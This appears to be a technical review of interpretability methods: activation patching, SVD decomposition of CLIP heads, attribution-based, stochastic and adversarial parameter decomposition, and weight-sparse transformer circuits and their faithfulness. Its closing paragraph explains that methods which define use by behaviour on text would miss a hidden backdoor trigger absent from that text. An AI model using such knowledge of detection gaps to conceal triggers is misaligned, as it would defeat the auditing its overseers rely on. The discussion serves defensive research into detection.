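Makelov and colleagues want the effect to remain after the disconnected part is removed, along with separate evidence about which components write the direction and which read it. Their residual-stream direction meets this standard. The inhibition heads write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Wu and colleagues look for a high flip rate on new examples, under a causal model more specific than "return the other input's answer". They don't accept a correlation between activations and a concept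 as evidence of a causal role. They would find a well-documented woken pathway interesting, as a sign of "latent causal structure".

A high flip rate isn't enough to show that the network uses the patched direction in normal runs. In the two-value example, patching along $(1,1)$ gives exactly the other input's output for every pair of inputs, so it would score 100% on any held-out set, yet the layer contributes nothing in normal runs. The cancelling-directions reading is harder to exclude, because it predicts the same outcome for every patch in the table. Makelov and colleagues reject it as implausible because exact cancellation between strong signals seems unlikely to be common, and the effect appears even with random weights.

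Another safeguard is checking whether the patched activation could occur naturally. The patch in the example produces $(3, 2)$, but the second value is 0 on every real input. Ahmad and colleagues partly address this by trusting their straight lines only for doses between the values that a neuron takes on the two real statements. This rules out extreme values of a single neuron, but a trained direction spread over thousands of neurons could keep each one within its normal range and still produce a combination that no text would cause.

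## Dividing the weights by the inputs on which they matter

Ablation and patching test a piece of the network chosen in advance, such as a head, a neuron or a direction. If the piece does two unrelated jobs, or half of one, even a careful test will give an unclear result. Several recent methods therefore use ablations to decide how to divide the weights into pieces, or train networks whose pieces are easier to separate. Most of these methods also record the inputs on which the network needs each piece.

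### Splitting a matrix without data

One can also divide a weight matrix without running the network. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that places images and text descriptions in one shared space. For every attention head in the last four layers of the image half, the paper uses the singular value decomposition to split the product $W_O W_V$ into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The written directions lead into the shared space, so they can be compared with the embeddings of short phrases. The paper describes each direction as a mixture of about five phrases, chosen to reproduce the direction well and to resemble one another. The phrases for the strongest part of one head include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for the strongest part of another include "late december",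 "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

These labels describe what each part could do. Gentile and colleagues note that a part's actual contribution also depends on how well the input matches its reading direction and on where the head attends. They use data afterwards, when they strengthen or weaken individual parts and test the edited model. The edits reduced the model's reliance on spurious cues, made it less sensitive to unsafe content, and improved its classifications. These results are good evidence that the edited parts affect the output on the test images, but they don't show which of the other parts the model uses. In GPT-2 Small's inhibition heads, the parts with the largest singular values were not the ones that mattered most for the names task.

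The singular value decomposition can also divide a matrix in the wrong way. The small network with three features in two dimensions carries them along directions 120 degrees apart, and these directions are the columns of its matrix $W$. The natural division has three parts, one per feature, but the decomposition gives at most two because $W$ has only two rows. Here both parts have the same strength, √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions would do equally well, and each part mixes several features. We can see the right division in this example because each feature has its own column, but in the middle of a language model the features arrive along unknown directions, and we need data to find out which ones occur.

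### Three requirements for a component

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of components of the same length. They call their method attribution-based parameter decomposition, and it trains the components to meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
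- Minimality: on any one input, a few of the components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component spans as few layers as possible and, within each matrix, as few directions as possible.

Dropping a requirement allows useless decompositions. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and minimal but not simple. Treating each weight as a separate component is faithful and simple but not minimal, because the network uses thousands of weights at once.

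Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible might be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and deleting the vector should have no effect when it doesn't. The network with three features behaves this way. If only the first feature is active, deleting the other two columns of $W$ leaves the outputs at 1, 0 and 0, because the −0.5s those columns produced were cut off at zero anyway.

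To find the components, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and trains them to match the original output. In three toy networks, the components were close to those Braun and colleagues expected. But each component has as many entries as the network has weights, so 10,000 components of a 67-million-parameter model would contain 670 billion numbers. The results also depend on choosing a good $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and on the gradient estimates, which can be poor.

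### Random partial ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, remove the need for $k$ and for gradient estimates. They split each weight matrix separately into subcomponents that read one direction $v_c$ and write one direction $u_c$:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

The matrix can be divided into more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so this works even for three features in two dimensions. Subcomponents that are always needed together can later be grouped into larger components.

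For each subcomponent, a small auxiliary network predicts its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent on input $x$, wholly or partly, without changing the output. In training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random factor

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

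and runs the network. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may keep anything from none to all of its strength. Training rewards outputs that match the original network's and penalises high importances, so an importance should stay high only if removing the subcomponent does damage.

The randomness matters when two pieces cancel. In the earlier example, a copier raised a logit by 4.9 and a canceller that read the token itself lowered it by 4.9. Deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only deletes all the unimportant pieces together could label both unimportant. If random factors instead scale the copier by 0.9 and the canceller by 0.2, the logit shifts by 4.9 × 0.7 ≈ 3.4. Avoiding such errors requires both importances to be near 1, so this definition counts both pieces as used even though their effects cancel.

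Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer:

| Network | Expected subcomponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5, one per feature | Found, with lengths within 1% on average |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40, one per feature | Found, with lengths within 1% on average |
| The same two networks with an identity matrix in the middle | 2 or 10 more, needed on almost every input | Found; the 2025 attribution-based method fails here |
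| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons | 100 in the neurons' input weights | Found, with matching neurons |
| The same kind of task spread over two or three MLPs | One per function, spread over the layers | Found, but slightly too strong in the two-layer case |

The identity matrix tests a known weakness of transcoders. A transcoder with more features can split even a linear map into smaller pieces, each active on fewer inputs. Subcomponents have to add up to the original matrix, and extra subcomponents stayed near zero.

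The results were less certain for the weights that carry the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't know beforehand whether to expect one piece per function or a single piece. The attribution-based method had split this matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. The random method found 50 subcomponents that the network needs nearly all the time, in effect one large component, and the researchers now think the earlier result came from a bad choice of $k$. They are probably right, but the two methods were built on the same requirements and still disagreed about a network with 50 neurons, which is a reason for caution with larger ones.

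### Adversarial ablation and a whole language model

The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) keep the subcomponents and the importances but add an optimiser that searches for the most damaging factors $r_c$, because random factors mostly test average cases. When they trained without this search, running it afterwards could find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that did more damage than random combinations.

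The decomposition has to hold for arbitrary combinations of the unimportant components because otherwise it could be a disguised lookup table. For each training text, someone could invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that text, and mark it important only there. Each output would be explained perfectly by a single component, but the decomposition would reveal nothing about how the network works. If the components for other texts may be switched on at the same time, this table no longer reproduces the outputs. The same condition makes it possible to combine explanations of separate texts, since adding the components needed for one text shouldn't change the output on another.

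VPD also has a new penalty on subcomponents that matter too often, because one subcomponent can hide two unrelated jobs. Let $s_c$ be the number of positions in a batch of text where subcomponent $c$ is important (the real penalty allows for fractional importances). The penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

A subcomponent that matters at 8 positions contributes 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4. Two subcomponents that each matter at 4 positions together contribute 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6, so training favours the split if it doesn't hurt the output.

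Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large mixed collection of text. They decomposed all its weight matrices except the embedding and unembedding. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position. In separate runs with half to four times as many available subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available features. This is fairly good evidence that the number in use reflects the model and not how many subcomponents are available.

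The decomposed model predicts text less well as more of it is removed:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of its training at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

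Although a loss of 2.94 is only 0.23 above 2.71, the original model reached that loss after 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents per position therefore account for the predictions of a noticeably weaker model.

The adversarial search shows a larger gap. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly over the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. So some combinations of subcomponents labelled unimportant drastically change the output.

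Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect complete robustness. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some logit. Their sum is typically about 0.3, which does little harm, but a search that keeps only the positive half can reach 5. To stop the search from exploiting such noise, the researchers make it use the same factors for every text in a batch. The figures above already include this restriction, so noise specific to single texts can't fully explain them. The researchers think much better robustness is possible.

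The subcomponents do explain some behaviour that is hard to assign to single heads. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both needed at more than 96% of positions, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others hardly changed it. An analysis by heads would have attributed this behaviour mainly to the head that attends most to the previous token.

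Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that matters when the model writes emoticons. They changed the direction it writes to favour the letter "o", and the model then used "o" more often. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects than the edit, but fine-tuning on 10 examples disturbed unrelated text more than the edit did. The researchers chose this case because it looked easy, so it is weak evidence about editing in general.

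### Training networks with few weights

Decomposition works on a finished network, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, change the training to make the weights easier to read. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. They can then make the model wider without adding nonzero weights. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. In a comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says the main attraction is the certainty that no interference weights remain.

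The models are trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that does each task well. A circuit's units are individual neurons, single channels of attention heads, and single coordinates that a layer reads or writes, and its connections are the nonzero weights between them. The search fixes every discarded unit at its average activation over the training text and keeps removing units as long as the loss on the task stays at or below a target. At equal loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models. Deleting only the circuit's units from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

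One circuit closes strings. In Python a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active on both kinds of opening mark. A second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
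3. The same head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last position, which sets the prediction.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Studying this task does not tell us what the other 32 do on other text. Some units in the circuit respond to more than one thing on ordinary code.

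A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and another compares the result with a threshold. If this is how the model counts, a long list should dilute the average, keep it below the threshold, and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists on the unpruned model, and it failed as predicted, as did dense models of similar ability. This supports the explanation much more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because the explanation predicted a failure that the researchers had not used to find it.

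### Small circuits that the full model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar two-layer models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But the search for circuits also succeeded on a nonsensical task, where it should have failed. Drori changed a pronoun task so that a sentence about a girl had to continue with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is", as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The search found about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the sensible version of the task.

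Other circuits solved sensible tasks differently from the full model. One head attended from the last word to the name in the full model, but attended equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit still gave the right answer because the surviving value channels were active only on names. Some units also changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the circuit.

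The clearest case uses sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. On those sentences, a circuit can choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, which is the correct method, or the one opposite to the second name's gender, which works just as well. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been using the second method. Of 100 searches from different random starts, 77 found circuits with a low enough loss, and many of those gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

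Drori suspects that normalisation accounts for part of this. When most of the units are deleted, the final normalisation magnifies whatever is left, as it does in self-repair. Holding the scale factors at their full-model values made the circuits much larger, and made them generalise better in one model and worse in another.

Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The post's experiments set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits of about 100 units. The evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits is therefore indirect. Gao and colleagues also tested deleting the circuit's units from the full model, but this doesn't answer the objection, since a unit can be necessary there and do a different job in the circuit. The bracket prediction does answer the objection, but only for the bracket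 circuit.

In the comments on the post, one researcher reports that replacing deleted units with averages usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with zeros in their team's experiments, the reverse of Drori's result. Another has seen the same problem when pruning graphs made with parameter decomposition. This commenter argues that, with enough units to choose from, a search can delete important ones whose effects happen to cancel in just the way the task requires. The proposed fix, which is built into VPD, is to keep the chosen units and pick randomly or adversarially which of the others to delete.

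### Describing when one weight matters

A circuit explains a weight's part in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when a single weight matters across ordinary text, without choosing a task or pruning the rest of the model. They set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and record the KL divergence from the intact model at each position. They then give a language model the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens on either side, and it writes a short Python function that returns true where it predicts the weight will matter.

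They test the function by switching the weight on and off according to its verdicts. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where the function is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss with it present only where the function is false. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

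Suppose the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. If restoring the weight only at positions where the function is true gives 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only at the other positions gives 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.9, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The function is allowed to be true at no more than half of positions, because a function that is always true would have perfect recovery. A function that is true at a random half of positions would score about 0.5.

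The language model writes 100 functions for each weight, and the best one is then tested on text that the model did not use to write it. The strictest measure counts a weight only if its average score on ten further samples is reliably high.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the function | Passes on new text | Passes the ten-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
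| Drori's sparse model, on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a standard dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover a sample of nonzero weights in the MLPs. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss pass the strictest test. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

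In Gao and colleagues' model, one weight matters on the words "import" and "from", and its function recovers the whole effect. Another weight, in the string-closing circuit, stops the model from predicting a closing mark while the string is still open. For this weight, functions of the current token alone scored at best −0.98, because a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Functions that could look back up to eight tokens reached 0.83.

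Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. A Python test on nearby tokens can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method fails on weights with such conditions. It would also fail on a weight whose work other weights take over, since removing that weight alone has little effect.

### What each method costs and which inputs it relies on

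| Method | Main cost | Inputs that decide what counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of CLIP's heads | No training and no data | None, until somebody tests an edit |
| VPD | 400,000 training steps and a large auxiliary network | The model's own kind of training text |
| Weight-sparse training with pruning | Training a new and inefficient model, then about a day of a researcher's work per circuit | The prompts of one task, with averages from the training text |
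| A function for every weight | 100 generated functions per weight and up to 200 further runs to score them | Text like the model's training text |

The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. They suggest decomposing a model on only one kind of text when that is all an investigator needs, which should take less compute. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the strongest ordinary ones, and it is still difficult to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary work, they have also begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, so that a sparse model can stand in for an existing dense one.

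Methods that define use by the model's behavior on text would miss a hidden trigger that never occurs in that text. VPD's subcomponents must add up to the original weights, so they would still contain the structure behind the trigger, but nothing in training would encourage separating it from its surroundings or giving it any importance. The per-weight test wouldn't find any position where it mattered either. In a weight-sparse model, the trigger's connections would at least be among the few nonzero weights, where someone reading the weights directly might notice them.
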